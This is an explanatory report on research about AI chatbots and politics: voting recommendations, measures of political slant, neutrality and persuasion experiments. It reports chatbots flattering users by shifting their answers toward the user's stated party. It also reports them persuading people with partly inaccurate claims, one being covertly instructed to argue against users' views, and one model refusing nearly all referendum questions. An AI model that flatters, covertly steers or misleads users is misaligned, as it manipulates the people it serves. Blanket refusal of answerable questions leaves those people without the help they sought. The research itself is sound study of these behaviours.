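*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a November 2026 paper by the political scientists William Atkinson and Paul Saproza, uses survey answers that 6,022 people gave after voting in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change versus economic growth. They also rated how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5.

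The researchers uploaded these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 people, and told it to name one party for each person and write nothing else. To judge its choices, they used this formula for each party's congruence with each voter:

congruence = −Σ w × |x − z|

x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is how important the issue is to the voter. The formula multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by its importance, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. The party positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on scales.

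Suppose a first-time voter leans towards lower taxes (8), is fairly open to immigration (4) and wants to put the climate before growth (3). She considers taxes very important (5), immigration not very important (2) and the climate somewhat important (4). Party A is one point away from her on every issue. Party C agrees with her exactly on taxes and the climate but wants to restrict immigration severely.

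| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party C | Party A loses | Party C loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Immigration | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Climate and growth | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Congruence | | | | | −11 | −12 |

Party A wins narrowly. If she lowers the importance of immigration from 2 ("not very important") to 1 ("not important at all"), Party A scores −10 and Party C scores −6, so Party C wins clearly even though none of her opinions has changed.

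The result also depends on how distance is measured. Some matching methods square each distance, so one large disagreement counts for much more than several small ones. Under that rule, Party A would stay ahead even after she lowered the importance of immigration, with a score of −10 to Party C's −36. A voting advice application can publish its rule so that users can see why a party ranked first. If she had told a chatbot only that she cared about taxes and the climate, it would have had to assume a weight for immigration, and she would not have known what that weight was.

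### What Gemini recommended

For just under 70% of voters, Gemini chose the party with the highest congruence, which Atkinson and Saproza call the expert model's choice. For the rest, it mostly chose another party on the same side of politics.

The far-right AfD gained most from this. Gemini recommended it to 29% of people, while the expert model recommended it to 19%. Just under 15% of the sample had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2% of people, compared with 5% for the expert model, and usually named the centre-left SPD instead.

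Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often than smaller parties in the training text because it gets so much coverage. Gemini might also have used a different rule, such as choosing the party that pushes hardest in the voter's preferred direction. That would explain the extra votes for the AfD, but it should have helped Die Linke too. The coverage explanation fits both results better, though the study can't confirm it.

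If they had followed Gemini's advice, just over half of the voters would have voted for a party closer to their views than the one they chose. Just over a third would have voted for the same party, and about 12% for a party further from their views. The average gain in closeness was 7.84, equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer to a party on an issue of the highest importance.

These gains apply only to the three issues. Someone who chose a party for its policy on rents, or because they trusted its leader, would count as having chosen poorly if the party was far from them on immigration. The comparison therefore favours Gemini, which had to consider only the issues that the researchers then scored.

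People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and people with the least education gained 32% more than those with the most. Both groups probably had more room to improve. Older voters gained more than younger ones. The study included only people who had voted, so it doesn't show how well Gemini would advise young people who don't usually vote.

When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, Gemini recommended each party to about the same share of people as before, so its lean towards the AfD wasn't a fluke of one run. But it recommended a different party to 15% of people, even though their answers hadn't changed.

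The paper is unclear about whether Gemini was given people's past votes. It lists the party each person had voted for among the data kept for the task, but also states that Gemini received only people's preferences and priorities. If Gemini was given the votes, it doesn't seem to have copied them much, because it named the same party for only about a third of people.

### Measuring slant without a recommendation

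Most researchers who study slant have a language model fill in a political questionnaire. A master's student found that ChatGPT gave clearly left-liberal answers to the StemWijzer, according to Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application* (2023). Newer models give similar results. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 language models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models were close together and to the left of the parliament's average, with no clear difference between Chinese and Western models.

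Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. His main analysis gave them the short official summary in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these questions, so he left it out of the comparison. The other models mostly agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP. They had agreed with the left-wing SP four percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the SP.

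Barmettler concludes that a left-wing lean on abstract questions doesn't predict how a model answers on concrete decisions. Memory may explain part of this finding. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 Swiss referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. It is hard to see how any political outlook could have predicted nearly all of those close votes, so GPT-5.4 had probably picked up many of the results in training. A model that repeats the results will look centrist if the centre parties usually back the winning side.

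Memory doesn't explain Grok's answers, since it rejected 45 of the 48 proposals. It rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, so its answers leaned against change rather than towards either political side. Language also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time.

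*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) uses a related method, in which models vote on proposals that have already come before a parliament. Their votes can then be compared directly with the parties' real votes. This method may have the same problem with memory if the parties' votes were in the training text.

Students rarely ask a chatbot how to vote, and more often ask it to explain or argue something. Researchers can test these answers for political slant with *paired prompts*, which make the same request from opposite sides. For example, they might ask for the best case for rent controls and then the best case against, and check whether both answers are equally thorough.

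Anthropic tests Claude this way, with its own models as graders. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a chatbot might write a full case for rent controls but, when asked for the case against them, say only that the issue is complicated. Neither answer would be rude or inaccurate, but the chatbot would be helping only one side.

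OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. The company tested this with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded from five political viewpoints, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. An automated grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
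- stirring up the user's emotions
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the older models GPT-4o and o3. The answers were close to objective for neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased for emotionally charged ones, according to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide. This suggests that a student who asks about rents calmly will usually get a fairer answer than one who asks angrily.

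A 30% reduction doesn't show how much bias is left, and OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the prompts and the grading rules itself. It has since released newer models. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of real-world answers show bias, but that counts all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If about 4% were political, as in Zu's records of public conversations, up to one in 400 political answers could show bias. That would still be low, but it depends on OpenAI's definition.

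A fourth method is to ask users. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues found that people overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as leaning left, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. When the models' instructions were changed slightly, many gave answers that users considered more neutral and trusted more. These ratings reflect tone and emphasis that a questionnaire misses, but they also depend on the raters' own views. An accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts in it.

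Questionnaires, paired prompts and ratings give different results partly because they test different things. A questionnaire forces a chatbot to choose an answer, even if it would decline to give an opinion in an ordinary conversation. Paired prompts show whether it helps both sides equally, and ratings show how its answers come across to readers. A chatbot could lean left on a questionnaire, treat both sides equally on paired prompts and still sound left-wing to most readers. Paired prompts and ratings are closer than questionnaires to how young people use chatbots to understand an issue.

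### Sycophancy

Questionnaire results also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two well-known political questionnaires and a large set of questions from Pew surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

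All six models leaned left on all three sets when they had no information about the user. On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, 70% to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," that share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the sentence mentioned a progressive Democrat instead.

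Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual tests of slant partly measure sycophancy, because the models treat an unidentified user as someone who expects left-wing answers. In a follow-up on 30 questions, the researchers asked the models to predict which answer the user wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when they had no information about the user. When asked who the user was likely to be, they nearly always described a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

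The wording of the added sentence may exaggerate the effect. A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer *as* a conservative Republican, in which case some of the shift would be role-play rather than agreement with the user. Adding that the user was a university researcher hardly changed the answers. This shows that the political label caused the shift, but not whether the models treated it as a role to play or as a description of the user.

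The researchers also found that the models that started furthest left shifted right the most, and they take this as a sign of sycophancy. This is weak evidence, because if all six models ended up in roughly the same place after the Republican sentence, those that started furthest left would have to move the most, whatever caused the shift. The much smaller shift for Democrats has a similar explanation, because answers that are already mostly Democratic can't become much more so.

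The shift is still large and appeared in every model, so a conservative and a progressive who ask the same question could each be told they are right. But few users state their party, and few in WildChat stated any political opinion. Arguing with a chatbot may also change its answers less than identifying with a party does, since Barmettler cites research in which models kept their original position on up to 95% of topics under pressure.

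Young people who are still forming their views may be affected differently from committed supporters. A 17-year-old who complains about her landlord may not have decided what she thinks of rent controls, but a sycophantic chatbot could respond as if she had. The German, Dutch and Danish tests of recommendations did not cover this, because they gave chatbots a list of each voter's opinions and no earlier conversations. Atkinson and Saproza point out that real users will often ask for advice in an account where earlier conversations can influence the answer.

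### What neutrality requires

Measuring slant requires deciding what an unslanted answer would look like. OpenAI counts it as a fault if an answer emphasises one side "where multiple perspectives are warranted", in MediaPost's words, but people disagree about when they are warranted.

One approach is to give each side's arguments equal space, as the makers of the scripted Dutch chatbot did. This is easy to check, but it can make a one-sided debate look balanced. It is also awkward when there are many parties, because a student may not want as much detail about a party with 1% of the vote as about one that is likely to govern.

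Another approach is to follow expert consensus. This works for factual questions, such as whether a rent cap reduces the number of new homes, but not for questions of value, such as whether there should be one. An honest answer would have to separate the two kinds of question, which political arguments often mix in a single sentence. Users may also rate a chatbot poorly for reporting the consensus if supporters of one party are more likely to reject it.

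Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, propose a standard for the narrower task of telling a voter what a party's position is. The answer should represent the position faithfully, neither praise nor criticise it, and be no more certain than the evidence allows. Meeting this standard doesn't require judging which party is right. The makers of wahl.chat, a chatbot for German voters, followed a similar principle. One of them, Michel Schimpf, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that they instructed it to present claims as a party's statements rather than as facts.

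Peters and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the positions of 15 German and Dutch parties. They gave each model a passage explaining a party's position, but in some tests they removed the passage, made it vague or added another that contradicted it. Three smaller AI models graded the answers. In the German results, the models met the grading standard 97% of the time when the passage was clear, compared with 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when another passage contradicted it.

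The errors depended partly on the party's name and the language of the answer, which suggests that the models filled gaps in the evidence with learned associations with that party.

The models also toned down the parties' language. If a party calls high rents "theft" and the chatbot reports that it has "concerns about affordability", the answer sounds more neutral but is less accurate. Such an answer could make a radical party seem moderate to a new voter who has never heard its leaders speak. Peters and colleagues count this as a failure of impartiality, though someone who judges neutrality by tone might see it as an improvement.

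### Whether chatbots should refuse to recommend a party

The companies' rules on recommendations have not worked consistently. Atkinson and Saproza report that before the 2024 American election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even to users who asked directly. When they pressed the models they tested, most named a party. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost all of the Swiss referendum questions, while its Gemini 3 Flash advised thousands of Germans on which party to choose. Both the models and the wording differed, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

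The Dutch authority wants companies to stop chatbots from giving any voting advice. Van der Burgt compared this to chatbots' existing refusal to help people make improvised weapons. The authority's main argument is that nobody can find out why a chatbot chose a particular party, whereas StemWijzer and Kieskompas explain their methods. Scale is another reason for caution, because a popular chatbot that favours one party could push a very large number of voters in the same direction, while a friend with odd political views might mislead only a few.

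Univers' *Asking AI which political party to vote for?* reports a concern that people may hand over the decision to a chatbot and think less about what kind of society they want. This concern would apply even if the chatbot were perfectly accurate. It could matter more for first-time voters, who have had less practice weighing one issue against another.

Refusing to recommend a party also has drawbacks. Gemini's advice would have moved far more voters to a party closer to their views on the three issues than to one further away, and those least interested in politics would have gained the most. If a chatbot turns them away, they might vote out of habit, copy a friend or stay at home. Refusing also doesn't remove slant, because a user can still ask for a comparison of the parties on three issues and choose one based on that. If the comparison favours one party, the user may be less suspicious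 of it than of an open recommendation.

Jianlong Zhu, who led the German chatbot trial before the 2024 European election, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that nobody should ask ChatGPT for the best party and then vote for it. But he said chatbots could help people learn about the parties and become more interested in politics. He thinks users should ask for information about parties rather than recommendations.

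A ban would be hard to enforce against small developers, who can build voting aids on top of the big companies' models. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that such tools were giving wrong information, including recommendations for parties that weren't standing. One of the tools, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator later took it offline. In written answers to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker*, 2026), the interior minister acknowledged that no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids. The government had stayed out of the matter to remain neutral during elections, and he was looking into whether that should change. The EU's AI Act classes systems used to influence voters as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for them, but the Dutch law to enforce it was still in preparation.

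A chatbot and a fixed formula could also split the work. The chatbot could explain what a rent cap is and help a user work out how much housing matters to her compared with taxes. Ordinary software could then calculate how well she matches each party, using positions the parties had confirmed. The same answers would always produce the same ranking, and she could change the importance of an issue to see whether a different party came first. Someone would still have to choose the issues and the rule for measuring the distance between users and parties, but they could publish both.

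## Experiments on how far chatbots change political opinions

A chatbot that argues for one side of a political issue can move adults' opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale in about nine minutes. The effect is close to zero when the chatbot only inserts the same kind of argument into everyday conversations about other things. The effect of a politically slanted tutor would be somewhere between the two, because a pupil who asks about rent controls wants a full answer but doesn't expect the tutor to argue for one side.

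### Chatbots told to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments and was published in *Science* in December 2025. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated how far they agreed with statements about a political issue. Most then talked to one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and afterwards they rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 positions on political issues and included about 91,000 persuasive conversations.

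A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, about three points less than talking to it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its experiments were much smaller. Giving the model personal information about the user, such as age, gender and party, added less than half a point on average.

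Chatbots were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but those claims were also less likely to be accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were rated accurate. A language model did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. In the setting that produced the most claims, only 62% of those made by the March version of GPT-4o were rated accurate. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they disagreed with it at the start. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

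The chatbots' persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A slanted tutor could therefore probably be persuasive using only true statements. David Rand, a senior author of the research, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

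### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which Nature published on the same day. In its experiments, chatbots argued for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

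Fewer people changed how they planned to vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. The effects were larger in Canada, where support for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points and support for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts and evidence, support for Poilievre rose by only 2.5 points.

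Americans may have changed their views less because they already knew a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which voters were easier to persuade about less familiar candidates. If that is the reason, a chatbot could have more influence in a local race that newspapers barely cover. The neutral VAA Bot, by contrast, had little effect on party preference.

In the American experiment, supporters who were not already certain to vote also became keener to vote if they talked to a chatbot on their own side. They ended up four or five points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale, than those who heard the opposing case. This could matter for young people, who are less likely to vote. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the Canadian experiment found no significant overall effect on either candidate's supporters.

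Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A student who asked for the best case for each candidate might therefore get a less reliable account of one side, even if both answers were equally enthusiastic.

Some of the change lasts. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. A student who read a slanted answer in early April could therefore still be a few points off their earlier view on polling day in May.

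### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chatbots seem to persuade people more than campaign advertisements do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, some participants watched a short video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that took the same side. The video raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

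Even so, a chatbot might not win more votes than an advertisement. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words in reply to what the participant had said. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who would never start a conversation about college fees.

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models that were then new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues tested. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that having the chatbots concentrate on facts did not make them more persuasive overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so.

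Chen and colleagues conclude that models have become more persuasive as their general abilities have improved. Their experiments are weak evidence for this, because they did not test old and new models side by side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 that found no sign of a large increase. A version of GPT-5.6 moved people by 12.6 points on 60 issues where earlier models had moved people by roughly 10 to 21 points. This doesn't show that persuasiveness has stopped growing, because effects often look smaller when researchers retest only the issues with the biggest earlier results.

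Chatbots can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The contest was in writing, which suits a system that can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds, so a good teacher talking to a class might do better.

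### When the chatbot hides its aim

Nature Asia (2025) points out that people in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. They also had to discuss the subject the researchers had chosen. Neither is usually true of ordinary chatbot use.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for whatever they liked. After about four weeks, some participants began to receive a version with a hidden aim. It argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

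After eight weeks, the opinions of people who used this version had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote on the policy. This small effect is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval starts at zero. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

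Four in ten people in the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to bring it up more often. When the chatbot did mention it, it typically wrote about 50 words on it, compared with more than 200 in the openly persuasive conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but they were no more persuaded.

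Timing partly explains the tenfold difference between the two methods. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people given the hidden version might have last heard the argument weeks before the final survey. Among those who had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the day before that survey, the hidden version's effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the British experiments, it would have fallen to about 0.14 after a month, only around four times the hidden version's effect.

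A company that tried this could also lose customers. Users of the hidden version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it any less during the experiment.

An earlier test by the same team is a better guide to what a slanted tutor could do. For about a week in July 2026, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some were randomly assigned a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health, and others were assigned one that covered benefits and harms equally. Neither disclosed its instructions. Participants, like pupils with an essay to write, had a reason to ask about the topic and no reason to expect that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

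People who used the one-sided chatbot ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who used the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine. The one-sided chatbot also made people less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful, and this effect was still detectable eight weeks later. A pupil could easily state such a belief as fact in an essay. The British learning trials, by contrast, detected no such effect on factual beliefs when GPT-4o argued for one side.

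The social media test was not part of the team's registered plan, and it covered one topic that isn't strictly political. Its chatbot also had instructions to take a side. Ordinary chatbots have a slant without such instructions, so they probably change a pupil's opinions less, but they could change them on many topics at once.

Few conversations give a chatbot an opportunity to change political opinions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, just over a month before the midterms. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Nearly 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

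### What reduces the effect

Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes no difference to how far it persuades them. The EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people this since August 2026, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether doing so protects them from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label, compared with 12.6 among people who saw no label. The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% in every group realised that they were talking to a chatbot.

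A third group also learnt that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and in which direction. This cut the shift in half, to 6.3 points. Requiring campaigns to disclose this information is promising, but it relies on the people behind the chatbot to be honest. It would do nothing about a slant that a company had hidden or didn't know about.

A more general warning can help protect users. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short paragraph before their conversation, explaining that language models can make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the chatbot's influence by 48%. In the second experiment, adding which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

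A teacher could cover that warning in five minutes, but participants read it immediately before the conversation, and nobody checked whether it still worked a week later. Every chatbot in the experiments was also trying to persuade, so they don't show how the warning affects trust in a balanced answer. A pupil who remembers it might become equally suspicious of one. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

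In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. The chatbot tried to correct that belief. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%.

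In this case, the warning made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. Among those who held the belief strongly, 34% of people given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those given the strongest warning. The warning also can't have been accurate for everyone, because the researchers told Democrats that the data leaned Republican and told Republicans the opposite. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could have the same effect, whether or not the accusation is true.

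People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more in the conversation. In a classroom, that would usually be a good sign, but these participants may have been defending their party rather than weighing the evidence. A useful lesson would make pupils harder to persuade with one-sided answers without making them resist sound ones more. Each experiment measured only one of these effects.

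### Whether young people are easier to sway

None of these experiments set out to test the common assumption that young people are easier to influence. They recruited adults, so they provide no evidence about 16-year-olds. Lin and colleagues explored after the fact how their results varied between people, but that kind of analysis can only suggest a difference between age groups, not establish one.

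Most of the samples are too small to answer this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 160 participants aged 18 to 24, split between three groups. An estimate of the fuller disclosure's effect on them would have a margin of error of about seven points, as large as the effect itself. In the eight-week experiment, about 440 people aged 18 to 29 completed the final survey. The margin of error for them would be more than twice the overall effect.

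The British experiments in Science are large enough to compare young and older adults precisely, but the main results don't include that comparison. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. If young adults were much easier to persuade and heavily overrepresented in the sample, the adjustment should have lowered the average effect. This is only weak evidence against a large age difference, because the adjustment would not reveal one if the sample's age mix was already close to the population's.

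Chatbots might sway young people more than older people, because new voters usually know less about the candidates and people seem easier to persuade about things they know little about. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information moved people of different backgrounds by similar amounts. And a 50-year-old who has never thought about basic income may have no firmer a view of it than a 19-year-old who hasn't either.

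Even if young people are no easier to persuade than adults, they could also be more exposed to a slanted chatbot, because school gives them reasons to ask about politics that most adults don't have. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden version could argue its position only when a conversation provided an opening, and for four in ten people it never did. If thirty pupils used it for an essay on rent controls, every one of them would provide that opening in a single evening.

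## Whether chatbots widen access to political information

Chatbots make political information easier to get for anyone who asks, but those who ask tend to be interested in politics already. This weakens the main educational argument for chatbots, which is that they will inform people who know little about politics.

According to the argument that chatbots widen access, many people don't bother to learn about politics because it takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. Chatbots cut that time by explaining things in plain words, at any level and in many languages, to people who might be embarrassed to ask a teacher. So, the argument goes, they reach people who would never fill in a voting advice application, those people ask about politics, and the answers serve them well. The argument holds only if all of these claims are true, since even a perfect explanation of rent controls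 doesn't help a student who never asks about them.

### Why staying uninformed can make sense

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that people can have good reasons to know little about politics, an idea known as *rational ignorance*. A voter who considers only her own interests would value learning about the parties at:

value of learning = q × p × B

q is the chance that learning leads her to switch to a party that is better for her, p is the chance that her vote decides the election, and B is what she gains if the better party wins. Suppose q is one in five, p is one in 100,000 and B is £10,000. Learning is then worth 2p to her. If she values her time at £10 an hour, two hours with the manifestos cost her £20.

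A chatbot that cuts the two hours to ten minutes reduces the cost to £1.67, still more than 80 times the benefit. So chatbots can't overcome rational ignorance through speed alone. But a voter who also cares how the result affects everyone else would put B far higher, and many people have reasons to learn that the formula leaves out, such as curiosity, homework or a rent increase.

These other reasons determine whom an easier-to-use source can help. A student who is curious, but not enough to read the manifestos, will still ask a chatbot, while one with no curiosity will do neither. If this is right, chatbots should mostly help people who are mildly interested in politics and have been put off by the effort.

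### What chatbots make easier

Zhu and colleagues report that people in the German trial before the 2024 European election liked being able to start without knowing the terminology or the background. More than half of those interviewed found the chatbot an easy way to get information about the parties. Ash and colleagues' BallotBot also made it easier to find facts deep inside an official guide.

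The benefit may be greatest for people who are used to chatbots. In the German trial, the odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge were 2.4 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used one. Daily users may know how to ask better questions. But the gains were self-reported, so daily users may also have reported larger ones because they think more highly of chatbots.

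Chatbots also require effort that other sources don't. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, a German study of who uses AI for news, points out that users have to think of a question, which takes some prior knowledge. Someone can skim a news site without knowing what to look for. Checking a chatbot's answer also takes time, and users who skip this step run a greater risk of believing something false.

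### People and elections that voting advice applications miss

Existing tools don't seem to reach the people who need them most. According to Stanford's team, people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. In *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, the VAA Bot's developers suspected the same of voting advice applications.

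Chatbots may not reach these people. In the German survey, conducted in the two weeks before the European election of June 2024, 43.8% of internet users aged 16 and over had used generative AI, and 36.5% of those had ever used it for general political information. That makes about 16% of internet users, while an estimated 37% of German voters had used the Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire. Chatbot use has grown a lot since the survey.

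Chatbots have a clearer advantage in elections that have no voting advice application. To build one, a team has to work out where every party or candidate stands on every statement, and few teams will do that for a town council or a contest within a party. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) offers free instructions that a voter can paste into a chatbot with web search. The chatbot then writes a profile of about 120 to 150 words on each candidate in everyday language, and gives more detail on request. Under the instructions, it must not recommend anyone and must state when it has found little evidence.

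Villaplana and Malý have not yet tested the instructions with real voters. A person who finds the instructions, copies them into a chatbot and reads the results is probably already following the contest.

*Benefits and Limitations of Using GenAI for Political Education and Municipal Elections* (2025) reports that generative AI could make local parties' programmes more accessible but had trouble with fine details and differences between parties. New voters need to know those differences to choose between similar parties.

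### Whether people with little interest in politics ask about it

Making political information easier to get may help only the people who already want it. The German survey of 1,461 people supports this objection. The 608 respondents who used generative AI rated how often they used it for politics, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Those who followed very little news almost never did, averaging 1.31 for general political information and 1.12 for information about the European election. The other users also did so rarely, averaging 1.75 and 1.59.

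When the researchers adjusted for political interest, trust in the media and other factors, the difference between the two groups remained statistically significant only for election information. This doesn't weaken the objection much, because people who follow little news are often uninterested in politics, and that lack of interest is supposedly what stops them from asking chatbots about it. Political interest was associated with more use of AI for all three purposes the survey covered.

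Two other results are more encouraging. Among people who were similar in other ways, those with less education used AI slightly more for election information and as a substitute for news. So did people who felt less of a *duty* to keep up with the news. These may be the mildly curious people who should benefit from a source that takes less effort to use. However, people with more education were more likely to use generative AI at all, which works against this pattern.

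Supporters of chatbots can reply that people already use them every day for other things. Nearly one in three American teenagers uses them daily, according to a survey cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). A teenager using a chatbot for chemistry homework can also ask it about rents in a few seconds, without finding a new website or deciding to start reading about politics.

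So far, most people who already use chatbots haven't asked them about politics. Around the 2024 general election in Britain, 32% of chatbot users sought political information from one, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. That is close to the German figure of 36.5%, though the questions differed.

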